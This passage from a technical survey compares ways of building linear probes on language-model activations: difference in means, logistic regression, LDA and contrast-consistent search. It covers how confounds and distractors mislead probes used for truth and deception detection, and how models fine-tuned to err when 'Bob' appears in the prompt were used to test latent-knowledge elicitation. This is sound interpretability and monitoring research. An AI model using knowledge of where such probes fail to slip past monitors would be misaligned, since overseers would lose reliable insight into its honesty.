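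On real activations, a probe's weights often point in a very different direction from the difference in means. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern converted from the weights was almost identical to the difference in means, with a median cosine of 0.99, but the weights themselves had a median cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The pattern and the difference in means would contain the same confounds, so their close agreement is not evidence that either is clean.

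*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found much closer agreement between logistic weights and the difference in means. Their average cosine for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, and for honesty it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lowest figure to classes that overlapped more. Overlap probably isn't the whole explanation, because if the noise were equal in every direction, the two would agree however much the classes overlapped. A strong penalty also keeps a logistic probe near the difference in means, so cosines from different studies are hard to compare.

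*How Language Models Choose Sides* provides some direct evidence of a distractor in real scores. It plotted each example's score against the largest remaining direction of variation. The two were partly aligned for difference in means in Llama-3.1-8B, but not for the logistic probe. This would be expected if difference in means leaves a distractor in the score and logistic regression cancels it. However, the two plots used different layers, so the estimator may not be the only cause.

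Images make it easier to check which estimator finds the concept, because one can add the concept to a picture and see which way the activation moves. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) does this with timestamps pasted onto photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and parts of cartoon birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, and for all three data sets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a max-margin classifier were, but the classifier's weights better separated images with the concept from those without it.

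They then used each direction to train networks not to rely on an artefact, by penalising sensitivity along that direction. In the network they studied most, the share of the decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62 percent to 26 percent with the difference in means, but only to between 54 and 60 percent with four kinds of classifier weights. In two other networks, no method changed this share much. The researchers leave to future work the case where one concept correlates with another, so their results support using the difference in means against distractors but don't show how it handles confounds.

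### Why removing the pattern removes the linear information

The choice between pattern and filter also matters for erasing a concept. In the formality example, projecting out the filter (1, −1) moves the class means from (±1, 0) to ±(0.5, 0.5). The means still differ, and a new linear probe can reach 75 percent accuracy. Projecting out the pattern c leaves only the second coordinate, which is +1 for formal and −1 for casual passages in both classes, so a new probe can do no better than chance.

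*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) gives the general argument. Whether a linear probe can predict a label depends on the covariance between the activations and the label, which for two balanced classes is half the difference in means. Suppose an erasure subtracts a multiple of a vector d from every activation, where the multiple is a linear function of the activation. This changes the covariance by a multiple of d, so it can make the covariance zero, and the class means equal, only if d points along the original covariance, which is the pattern. When the means are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on average loss, a result that Marks and Tegmark take from earlier work on erasure.

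This holds only for linear probes and only for data with the same correlations. In one experiment by Fel and colleagues, an image network kept training while an erasure method equalised the class means at one of its layers. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A nonlinear probe still reached more than 0.98, because the two classes varied in different ways around their shared mean. The result can also fail when the correlations change. In the earlier example with w = (1, 3), the conflict cases were still easy to tell apart after projecting out the confounded direction.

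Fel and colleagues state that the difference in means is the right direction only if other factors are controlled. They controlled for them in an experiment on birds in front of land or water, where the background always matched the type of bird in the training set. They computed the background direction from separate images of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so that the bird cancelled out of the difference. They then trained a classifier on a frozen network with a penalty for using that direction. With a linear classifier, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background exceeded 95 percent, compared with about 61 percent when they instead penalized the direction that best detects the background.

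### What causal tests can and cannot show

If a network uses a direction to represent a concept, pushing activations along that direction should change what the network does. Marks and Tegmark tested this on two LLaMA-2 models. They trained probes on true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. They then asked the models to label statements about the meanings of Spanish words TRUE or FALSE. They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and subtracted it at the end of each true one. An effect of 0 means the answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse.

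| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, difference in means had a larger effect than logistic regression with all four sets of true and false statements tested, usually by a wide margin, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, their effects were much closer, and logistic regression had the larger effect in two of eight comparisons.

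Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the added vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would give the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. For difference in means, the added vector is then the full difference between the class means. For a logistic probe, it is only the component of that difference along w, which gets shorter as the angle between them grows. At 80 degrees, it would be 17 percent as long. The added vectors therefore differ in length as well as direction, and a test with equal lengths might show a smaller gap.

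The last two rows of the table are a stronger reason for caution. Those probes were trained on ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, with no true or false statements. Yet in the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from this data had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on judgements of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between likelihood and truth in the Spanish statements may be responsible, but they list the result among their open questions.

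A heavily confounded direction can pass a test that adds it to an activation and measures the effect on the model's answer. Suppose the answer depends on whether a passage is code but not on its language. At ρ = 0.9, the gap between the class means is 2c + 1.6k. Adding this vector to a prose activation moves it by the full 2c along the code direction, so the effect is 1, the same as for a clean direction. The test cannot detect the Spanish component, which makes up 85 percent of the vector's squared length, because it has no effect on this answer.

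The confound could well affect other outputs, which matters because researchers use the same vector to steer models. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the difference in means is, up to scale, the vector used in contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, and the "refusal direction" from work on why models decline requests. Steering a model towards code with the confounded vector would also push it towards Spanish.

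Training data that breaks a correlation does not reliably strengthen a probe's causal effect. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities, the two effects they measured for difference in means in the 13B model rose from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97. When they added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements, the effects fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53, even though the new probes were more accurate on the Spanish statements.

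The probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on data sets where likelihood and truth conflicted. In negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the likely ending is often false.

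## Correcting for covariance, and the estimators compared

A difference-in-means probe uses only the two class averages and ignores how activations vary around them. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the code is English, so the language coordinate varies a lot among passages with the same label, while the code coordinate hardly varies. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses this difference to reduce the weight on the confound.

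### How LDA discounts the confound

LDA sets

w = V⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages and V is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. If two coordinates don't correlate within a class, as in the running example, multiplying by V⁻¹ just divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its within-class variance.

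At ρ = 0.9 the average for code is (1, 2.4), which is half the difference between the class means. Along the concept coordinate, code passages differ only by noise, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Along the confound coordinate, nine tenths of them lie around +3 and one tenth around −3. This gives a variance of 9 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.24, or 3.28 with the noise. The weights are therefore

1/0.04 = 25 on the concept and 2.4/3.28 ≈ 0.73 on the confound.

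English code scores 25 − 3 × 0.73 ≈ 22.8, so the probe classifies it correctly. The probe's direction tilts less than 2 degrees from c towards k, compared with 67 degrees for difference in means on the same data.

Equivalently, LDA picks the direction with the largest gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. The gap along k is 4.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.8, a ratio of 2.7. The gap along c is only 2, but the standard deviation is 0.2, a ratio of 10. Mixing in a little of k raises the ratio to 10.3, so LDA still gives the confound a small weight.

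The correction depends entirely on conflict cases, and it disappears as they become rare:

| Agreement rate ρ | Weight on concept | Weight on confound | Tilt towards k | New conflict cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 0.73 | 1.7° | almost none |
| 0.98 | 25 | 3.9 | 9° | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 25 | 7.4 | 17° | 30% |
| 0.995 | 25 | 13.6 | 28° | 99.7% |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 72° | practically all |

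At ρ = 1, language varies within a class only by noise. Both variances are then 0.04, so dividing by them doesn't change the direction, and LDA gives c + k, the same as difference in means.

The probe starts to get typical conflict cases wrong when they make up less than about 0.9 percent of the training data. Making the confound longer barely changes this threshold, which stays below 1 percent even if k is a hundred times as long as c. A longer k increases both the mean gap and the variance that the conflict cases produce. The length of the mean gap is therefore a poor measure of salience for LDA, which gives more weight to consistent differences, meaning those that are large relative to the variation within each class.

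Least-squares regression on labels of +1 and −1 gives the same direction as LDA when the classes are balanced. It minimises the average of (y − w·x)², which equals the average of (1 − y(w·x))² because y is +1 or −1. The loss therefore penalises a margin above 1 as much as one equally far below it, which links LDA to the losses that favour equal margins. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the least-squares margins are 0.98 on agreeing examples and 0.82 on conflict cases.

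### The estimators on one example

We can compare the estimators by scaling each w to length 1 and calculating the score at the centre of the English code cloud. A positive score is correct, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every row.

| Estimator | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | −2.4 | −2.5 |
| LDA | 1 | 0.9 | −2.5 |
| Max-margin, noiseless points | 1 | 1 | −2.5 |
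| First principal component | −3 | −2.6 | −2.5 |

The first principal component uses no labels, so its sign is arbitrary; in the table, Spanish code has a positive score. This component follows language even when the data is balanced. The other three methods agree when the training set has either no conflict cases or enough to balance the confound, and differ only when it has some but too few.

The max-margin row is the least realistic, because a max-margin probe trained on few examples in thousands of dimensions can memorise the conflict cases and still get new ones wrong.

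LDA has a similar problem. With fewer examples than dimensions, V has no inverse, so LDA needs a substitute. One option is the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. In the running example with 1,000 passages and 4,000 dimensions, a standard approximation for random noise suggests that this probe needs about 34 conflict cases to classify typical new conflict cases correctly, compared with about 9 per 1,000 when data is unlimited.

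The angle between two probes is a poor guide to how differently they classify. At ρ = 0.99, the LDA probe has a cosine of 0.96 with c, yet it gets 30 percent of new conflict cases wrong, because new passages vary so much along the small part of w that points towards k. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses a cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For centred data, this equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. The weighted cosine between the LDA probe and c is 0.75 on data where language and code are independent.

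The paper tested the measure on Llama-3.3-70B with 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general text classification. For two probes trained on different datasets, the first probe's AUROC on the second probe's dataset was close to a linear function of their weighted cosine. Computing the weighted cosine requires labels from the new source, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

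### LDA and logistic regression in simulation

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared LDA with logistic regression on simulated data much like the running example. They treat LDA as a simple generative classifier, which models the inputs in each class and then picks the class that makes a new input more likely. A generative classifier has to model every feature, whereas logistic regression models only the label given the input, which makes it prone to gradient starvation.

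In the simulation, the concept coordinate was the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, small enough for the concept alone to classify the data perfectly. The confound was exactly +B or −B, and its sign matched the label's in 90 percent of examples. Another 1,024 coordinates contained only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Li and colleagues varied the number of training examples and averaged over 25 runs.

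The two methods were about equally accurate on new data from the training distribution, but LDA did much better on conflict cases. Logistic regression kept a significant weight on the confound until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA gave it almost none with as few as 16. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise coordinates. This fits the memorisation argument, in which fitting noise makes a probe less accurate on new examples and relying on the confound compensates on nine examples out of ten.

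The result with 16 examples may not carry over to real activations. At that sample size, the within-class covariance has no inverse. If the software uses the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, any direction that does not vary within the classes gets zero weight. About 18 percent of samples of 16 contain no conflict cases. In those samples, the simulated confound would drop out completely because it has no noise. A real confound always varies a little, so LDA would instead treat it as extremely consistent.

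Raising the concept's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6 reversed the ranking, and LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression on both the training distribution and conflict cases. Li and colleagues suspect that this variance is the most important factor, because LDA reduces the weight of any feature that is inconsistent within a class, including the concept.

The running example shows the same effect on LDA. If the noise along c rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at ρ = 0.9, the concept's weight falls from 25 to 2.8, while the confound's stays at 0.73. LDA then gets about 36 percent of conflict cases wrong, compared with 5 percent for a probe that uses only the concept. LDA's overall error on the training distribution is still slightly lower than that probe's, at 3.8 percent compared with 4.8. This explains why LDA becomes less robust, but not why logistic regression does better, since a noisy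 concept also makes the confound useful to logistic regression.

Li and colleagues compared logistic regression and LDA on 32 training examples in 1,024 dimensions, varying the size of the confound and the amount of noise, and plotted the results in what they call phase diagrams. Logistic regression was better on both the training distribution and the shifted data when the extra coordinates had little noise, and LDA was better on both when they had a lot. In between, when the confound was also strong enough, logistic regression was better on the training distribution and LDA on the shifted data. The opposite split almost never occurred. As the concept became noisier, LDA relied more on the confound and the noise.

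The researchers also trained generative image and text classifiers from scratch and compared them with ordinary classifiers. On photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, the generative classifier had 79 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 32 percent for the ordinary one. On toxic comments, the generative classifier did better on the worst group (61 percent compared with 53) but worse on average (80 percent compared with 91). These classifiers are entire networks that learn their own features, so the gains are weak evidence about a linear probe on a frozen model.

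### Comparisons on data from the same source

When training and test examples come from the same source, methods that account for covariance usually beat difference in means on language models, but only slightly on most concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared the three estimators on 17 concepts, including deception, negation and urgency, in six models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each probe had 400 training examples and 100 test examples. Both members of each matched pair went into the same set, so no probe could score well by recognising a near-copy of a training example.

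The average AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for LDA and 0.965 for difference in means. The median gap between logistic regression and difference in means was 0.008, because the failures were concentrated in a few concepts. In 54 of the 102 concept-model combinations, difference in means reached 0.99, and logistic regression added 0.002. In the 22 where it fell below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. Most of those 22 involved deception, threat severity, causation or authorisation.

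Difference in means probably did worse partly because of distractors, which logistic regression and LDA can cancel but it can't. For causation, threat severity and authorisation, logistic regression did at least as well as its own average, so the information was present and difference in means failed to isolate it.

However, a test on data from the same source can't show whether the extra accuracy comes from the concept or from a confound. Language models wrote the pairs, and human raters judged the deception and causation pairs to be valid examples of the intended contrast in only about 63 percent of ratings. The negative examples for these concepts often expressed the opposite of the concept when they should have lacked it. Because there were more dimensions than examples, logistic regression could also pick up small regularities in the writing that separate the classes. The result shows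 that difference in means misses some linearly available information about the label, but that information may not be about deception.

Difference in means can also need more data in some models than in others. Henry computed the direction separately on two halves of the pairs. Their cosine averaged about 0.97 in seven models but only 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B, where the differences between paired activations spread over many more directions. Extrapolating from a fitted curve suggests that a typical concept would need around 930 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 63 in GPT-2. A trained probe still detected the concepts well in Gemma-2-2B, so the low agreement reflects a noisy average more than a missing concept.

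### Comparisons on new sources

The ranking is less stable on new sources. An early comparison, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, used the 2023 model Llama-2-13B-chat. It trained about 1,500 probes, using eight methods on 18 datasets at ten layers, and tested each on the other datasets. Most methods did about equally well. The single best probe used difference in means and recovered 92.8 percent of the accuracy of the best probes trained directly on each dataset. LDA did better than difference in means on the source it was trained on, but much worse than the other methods elsewhere. A researcher from the *Geometry of Truth* project replied that they had found the same.

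Two differences might explain why LDA was the more robust method in the simulations but not here. First, the simulated noise had the same covariance in training and testing, and only the agreement between concept and confound changed. A different dataset changes the covariance too, so an LDA probe that has learned to cancel a distractor in statements about cities may apply the wrong correction to film reviews. Second, each probe had only 400 training questions for activations with 5,120 dimensions, so the estimate of V must have been poor. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

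The results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) changed between versions. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the first version, the task was addition, and the first digit of Bob's sums was always one too high. They trained probes on Alice's easy problems and tested whether the probes could detect the correct answer on Bob's hard ones.

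On Alice's problems, "the answer is correct" and "the model will call it correct" nearly always agree. Bob's problems provide the conflict cases, and the probes saw none of them in training, so the training data is close to the ρ = 1 column of the table. The covariance correction relies on examples where the two labels differ. With almost none in training, LDA is unlikely to separate truth from the model's output.

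In the first version, difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for LDA. Mallen and Belrose mention a possible explanation from earlier theory, which is that the difference in means always makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of any useful linear probe. This rules out the worst failures, but the guarantee is weak because even a probe at 86 degrees would satisfy it.

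The later version extended the test to 12 datasets, covering topics such as capital cities, sentiment and whether one sentence contradicts another. It measured how far each probe closed the gap between the model's accuracy as Bob and as Alice. The best method was now logistic regression on contrast pairs, which closed 75 percent of the gap. A contrast pair is two copies of a question that differ only in the answer at the end, and the probe takes the activations of both copies as input.

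Much of this improvement seems to come from the pairs. In a comparison that left out the largest model, logistic regression and difference in means both closed 68 percent of the gap without pairs, while LDA closed 59 percent. With pairs, logistic regression closed 76 percent and difference in means closed 71 percent. Difference in means still generalised better from easy to hard questions, but not from truthful to untruthful contexts.

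The ranking also depended on details unrelated to the estimator. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models' weights instead of adding a small set of adjustments, difference in means without pairs fell from 68 to 57 percent and logistic regression only to 63. Across three sets of prompt templates in Mistral 7B, however, difference in means closed 74 to 78 percent of the gap, while logistic regression closed 57 to 70 percent and LDA 48 to 73. These models are all from 2023, and the researchers had trained the errors into them.

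In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions written in textbook style. They then tested the probes on the same kind of questions rewritten as patient messages, clinical notes and casual posts, with the facts unchanged.

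Difference in means beat logistic regression on clinical notes, the hardest style, in all four models, by an average of 0.070 AUROC. The choice of estimator made little difference on the other styles. In a breakdown with a larger test set, logistic regression was slightly ahead in 10 of the 12 comparisons on those styles, and the overall averages were 0.724 for difference in means and 0.721 for logistic regression. The comparison slightly favoured logistic regression because the researchers had chosen the layers where it did best on textbook questions.

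A stronger L2 penalty moves a logistic probe towards difference in means, so it should narrow the gap between the two. It is therefore doubtful that the penalty makes logistic regression rely too much on the textbook style, as Mishra and colleagues think. They used a fixed penalty and about 800 training texts, so the penalty may have been too weak. Perhaps the logistic probe learned to cancel distractors in textbook prose, and these corrections no longer worked on the abbreviated sentences of clinical notes. Training probes at several penalties would test this.

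The choice of tokens can reverse which estimator does better on new sources. In the deception experiments in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of 0.996 on its own source but 0.571 on two new ones. Difference in means on the last token fell from 0.948 to 0.696. But logistic regression on activations averaged over the tokens reached 0.722 on the new sources, the best result there. Averaging may remove some of the token-specific noise that a logistic probe would otherwise fit.

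Scores also differed greatly between the two new sources. In one, as in the training data, honest and deceptive answers had identical wording, and every probe except last-token logistic regression scored above 0.95. In the other, the answers themselves contained the deception, and no probe scored above 0.706. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), another study of lie detection, tested four alternatives to logistic regression and found that difference in means was generally the weakest of the four.

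### Choosing an estimator

If researchers know the confound and can label it, balancing the four groups matters more than which estimator they use. Difference in means, LDA and a max-margin probe all recover c in the balanced running example. On real data they would still differ in how they treat distractors and noise.

LDA is most useful when the confound is unknown, at least a few percent of the training examples are conflict cases, and there are many more examples than dimensions. The concept must also show up consistently, and lying, for example, may not. Logistic regression with a weak penalty is a reasonable alternative when the concept is noisier, as long as the probe can't memorise the conflict cases.

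With few examples, difference in means is the safer choice, especially with matched pairs. It is also a good choice when the new source is likely to have different distractors. It is a poor choice when a long confound correlates even weakly with the label, because it fails well before LDA does.

A compromise is to add a constant τ to each within-class variance before inverting V. At τ = 0 this is LDA, and as τ grows it approaches difference in means. Such regularisation is necessary when data is scarce, but it weakens the correction for the confound. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the probe misclassifies typical conflict cases once τ exceeds about 0.48. Tuning τ on held-out data from the training source would not reliably prevent this, because conflict cases are rare there too.

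If ρ = 1, the covariance of the training data can't help. One could replace V with the overall covariance of a broad collection of unlabelled passages in which language and code vary independently. But in the running example this has the same effect as standardising, so the probe still gets more than half of the conflict cases wrong. Even a few labelled conflict cases would be more useful.

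## Probes trained without labels: principal components, clustering and contrast-consistent search

If half the code and half the prose in the training set is Spanish, language is uncorrelated with the label, and the supervised estimators all recover c in the running example. A probe trained without labels can still learn to detect Spanish, because it is trained only on the activations and language is the largest pattern in them.

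Researchers accept this risk because good labels are sometimes unavailable. If a language model can solve problems that its overseers can't, nobody can reliably mark its answers right or wrong, and a probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true.

### How a balanced feature takes over

To use the first principal component as a probe, one puts the threshold at the average score and treats the two sides as the two classes. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the variance of the score for a w = (w₁, w₂) of length 1 is

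1.04w₁² + 9.04w₂²,

where 1 and 9 are the squared lengths of c and k, and 0.04 is the noise. Since w₁² + w₂² = 1, the variance is largest at w = (0, 1), which lies entirely along k. This probe gets the language of nearly every passage right, and is no better than guessing at code.

With unlimited balanced data, the first component points exactly along whichever of k and c is longer, even if one is only 1.1 times as long as the other. It mixes the two only when they correlate or when their directions are not at right angles.

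Clustering has the same problem. Two-cluster k-means picks the two centres that minimise the average squared distance from each example to the nearer centre. Ignoring noise, grouping the passages by language puts the centres at (0, 3) and (0, −3), with an average squared distance of 1. Grouping them by code puts the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with an average of 9. The usual algorithm moves the centres step by step and can stop at the code grouping if it starts near it. But people normally run it several times and keep the run with the tightest clusters, so here they would keep the language grouping and discard the correct one.

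The code direction is still the second principal component, and a handful of labelled passages would identify it. Labels would also expose the failure immediately, so it is easier to detect than a shortcut. But people mostly want unsupervised probes for cases where they have no labels to test with.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to steer an unsupervised probe towards truth. It uses the logical constraint that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

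CCS takes a set of yes-or-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs the language model on both texts and records an activation for each, usually at the last token. The activation is x⁺ for the "Yes" version and x⁻ for the "No" version.

The most obvious difference between the two is the final word. To remove it, CCS normalises the two sides separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they consider this less important.)

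The probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true,

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

and training chooses w and b to minimise the average, over all pairs, of the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so by itself it would allow a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5. The confidence term penalises this, because it is zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero. The outcome can depend on the random starting point, so Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The answer to a new question is "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

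The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". If we replace every probability p with 1 − p, the consistency term stays the same, and a confident pair still has one probability near 0 and the other near 1. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the better one, so their accuracies use one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to identify the sides without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one should be true and the other false. The statement that both are true must then be false, so the side it falls on is the "false" side. This works only if the network also represents the truth of such combined statements.

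CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, averaged over ten data sets and five models from 2022 or earlier. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7 percent. Probes trained on one data set often did about as well on another, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". This is decent evidence that CCS often found something more general than a quirk of one data set.

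### What pairing and normalisation remove

We can extend the running example to see which features CCS could pick up. Suppose that each question asks whether a passage is code. Let y = +1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let s record the passage's language as before. Let a = +1 for the text that ends in "Yes" and −1 for the one that ends in "No". The completed text is true when a and y have the same sign, that is, when a·y = +1. Write its activation as

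x = a·u + s·k + a·y·c + a·s·q + noise.

Here u is the direction for the answer word and c is now the direction for the truth of the completed text. The vector q stands for a combination of answer and language: it is added for "Yes" after a Spanish passage or "No" after an English one, and subtracted otherwise. This is an XOR feature, of the kind that networks seem to carry even without an obvious use for it. If y and s are balanced, the parts behave as follows:

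| Part | What it encodes | Difference x⁺ − x⁻ | Difference after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·u | the answer word | 2u | 0 |
| s·k | the passage's language | 0 | 0 |
| a·y·c | whether the text is true | 2y·c | 2y·c |
| a·s·q | answer and language combined | 2s·q | 2s·q |

Taking the difference between the two activations in a pair removes k, however long k is, whereas the first principal component of single activations would have followed k. CCS works on the two activations separately, but it can't use k either, because a probe along k gives both texts in a pair the same probability, which the consistency term penalises.

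Pairing does not cancel features that depend on the question and the answer together. Truth is such a feature, which is why the method can work. But a·s·q has the same form as the truth term a·y·c, so any rule that removed every such combination would also remove truth. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) traces the failures of CCS to this problem, in which a feature that pairing should cancel remains in combination with the answer.

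If q is longer than c, the first principal component of the differences points along q. CCS also tends to find q. Suppose c has length 1 and q has length 3. Ignoring noise, a w of length 1 gives a loss of about 0.072 along c and about 0.002 along q. A longer w would bring either loss close to zero, so the loss doesn't rule out a probe for truth, but training reduces it faster along q. If the random initial w already points towards c, training may end up along c instead.

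An experiment by Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, supports this account. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, and removed one term of the loss at a time. On five data sets where full CCS had 87 to 100 percent accuracy, the confidence term alone still reached 81 to 100 percent, while the consistency term alone reached only 60 to 70 percent and did not improve when the trivial answer of 0.5 was ruled out in other ways. On film reviews, probes trained only for consistency had almost no component along the directions of highest variance, while those trained only for confidence had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first principal component. So most of the accuracy of CCS comes from the confidence term, which favours whatever varies most, and the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, contributes rather little.

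### Any yes-or-no property can minimise the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth, or even narrow the choice. Take any property h of the questions that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Let the probe give p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

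confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answer to each question is h.

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes too. Any probe can be made to match any sorting of the questions into two classes by replacing both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever it disagrees with that sorting. The loss stays exactly the same if the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which the original version does not quite do.

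Both theorems are about the loss, so they don't show that a linear probe could express h or that training would find it. In practice the activations restrict the choice, because a linear probe generalises to new questions only if they contain a suitable direction. But the theorems do remove the original reason to expect CCS to find truth in particular. Whether it does is an empirical question that depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

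### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues added features to the prompts and checked whether unsupervised probes detected those instead. They used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, all from 2022 or earlier. They compared three methods, each with 50 random seeds: CCS, the first principal component of the pair differences, and two-cluster k-means on the same differences. They used an untrained random probe as a lower baseline and logistic regression with labels as an upper baseline.

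In one experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and one text in each contrast pair ended in "positive" and the other in "negative". The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the rest. With the ordinary prompts, all three unsupervised methods detected sentiment well in Chinchilla. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50 percent. The principal component and k-means separated banana from shed instead, and so did many of the CCS runs, often perfectly. Because both texts in a pair had the same added word, subtracting one text's activations from the other's should have cancelled its effect. Presumably the network also represented the combination of word and answer, as in the term a·s·q.

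Logistic regression still classified the reviews well, so the activations contained information about sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on the training data, which is a weak test when the probe has thousands of weights. But Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 2023 model Mistral-7B with held-out reviews, and logistic regression was 94 percent accurate, compared with 53 percent for CCS.

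Despite the added words, the principal component and k-means did well on Chinchilla when the task was to choose the topic of a text, because the correct choice was more prominent in the model than the words were. The words generally had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The next experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural feature, a person's stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and each review was followed by a statement that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion was enough in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but in T5-FLAN-XXL the effect was clear only after several repetitions.

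The probes may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they may only have detected whether the answer repeated the word in Alice's sentence. Both explanations fit the data. Both features also depend on the question and answer in combination, so pairing does not remove either.

A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The prompt showed a few examples in which she named the topic of a text correctly, except that she always avoided the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts while doing well on the others. The principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct topic. T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect, and the CCS probes on T5-11B mainly learned whether a text was about a company.

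Ordinary changes of wording also mattered. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised probes, especially the principal component and k-means, did better in Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. A similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues on Mistral-7B suggests that the instructions made information that was already present more prominent. Logistic regression, which is trained with labels, had 81 percent accuracy with or without the instructions, while the principal component rose from 66 to 79 percent.

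### Three replies in defence of unsupervised probes

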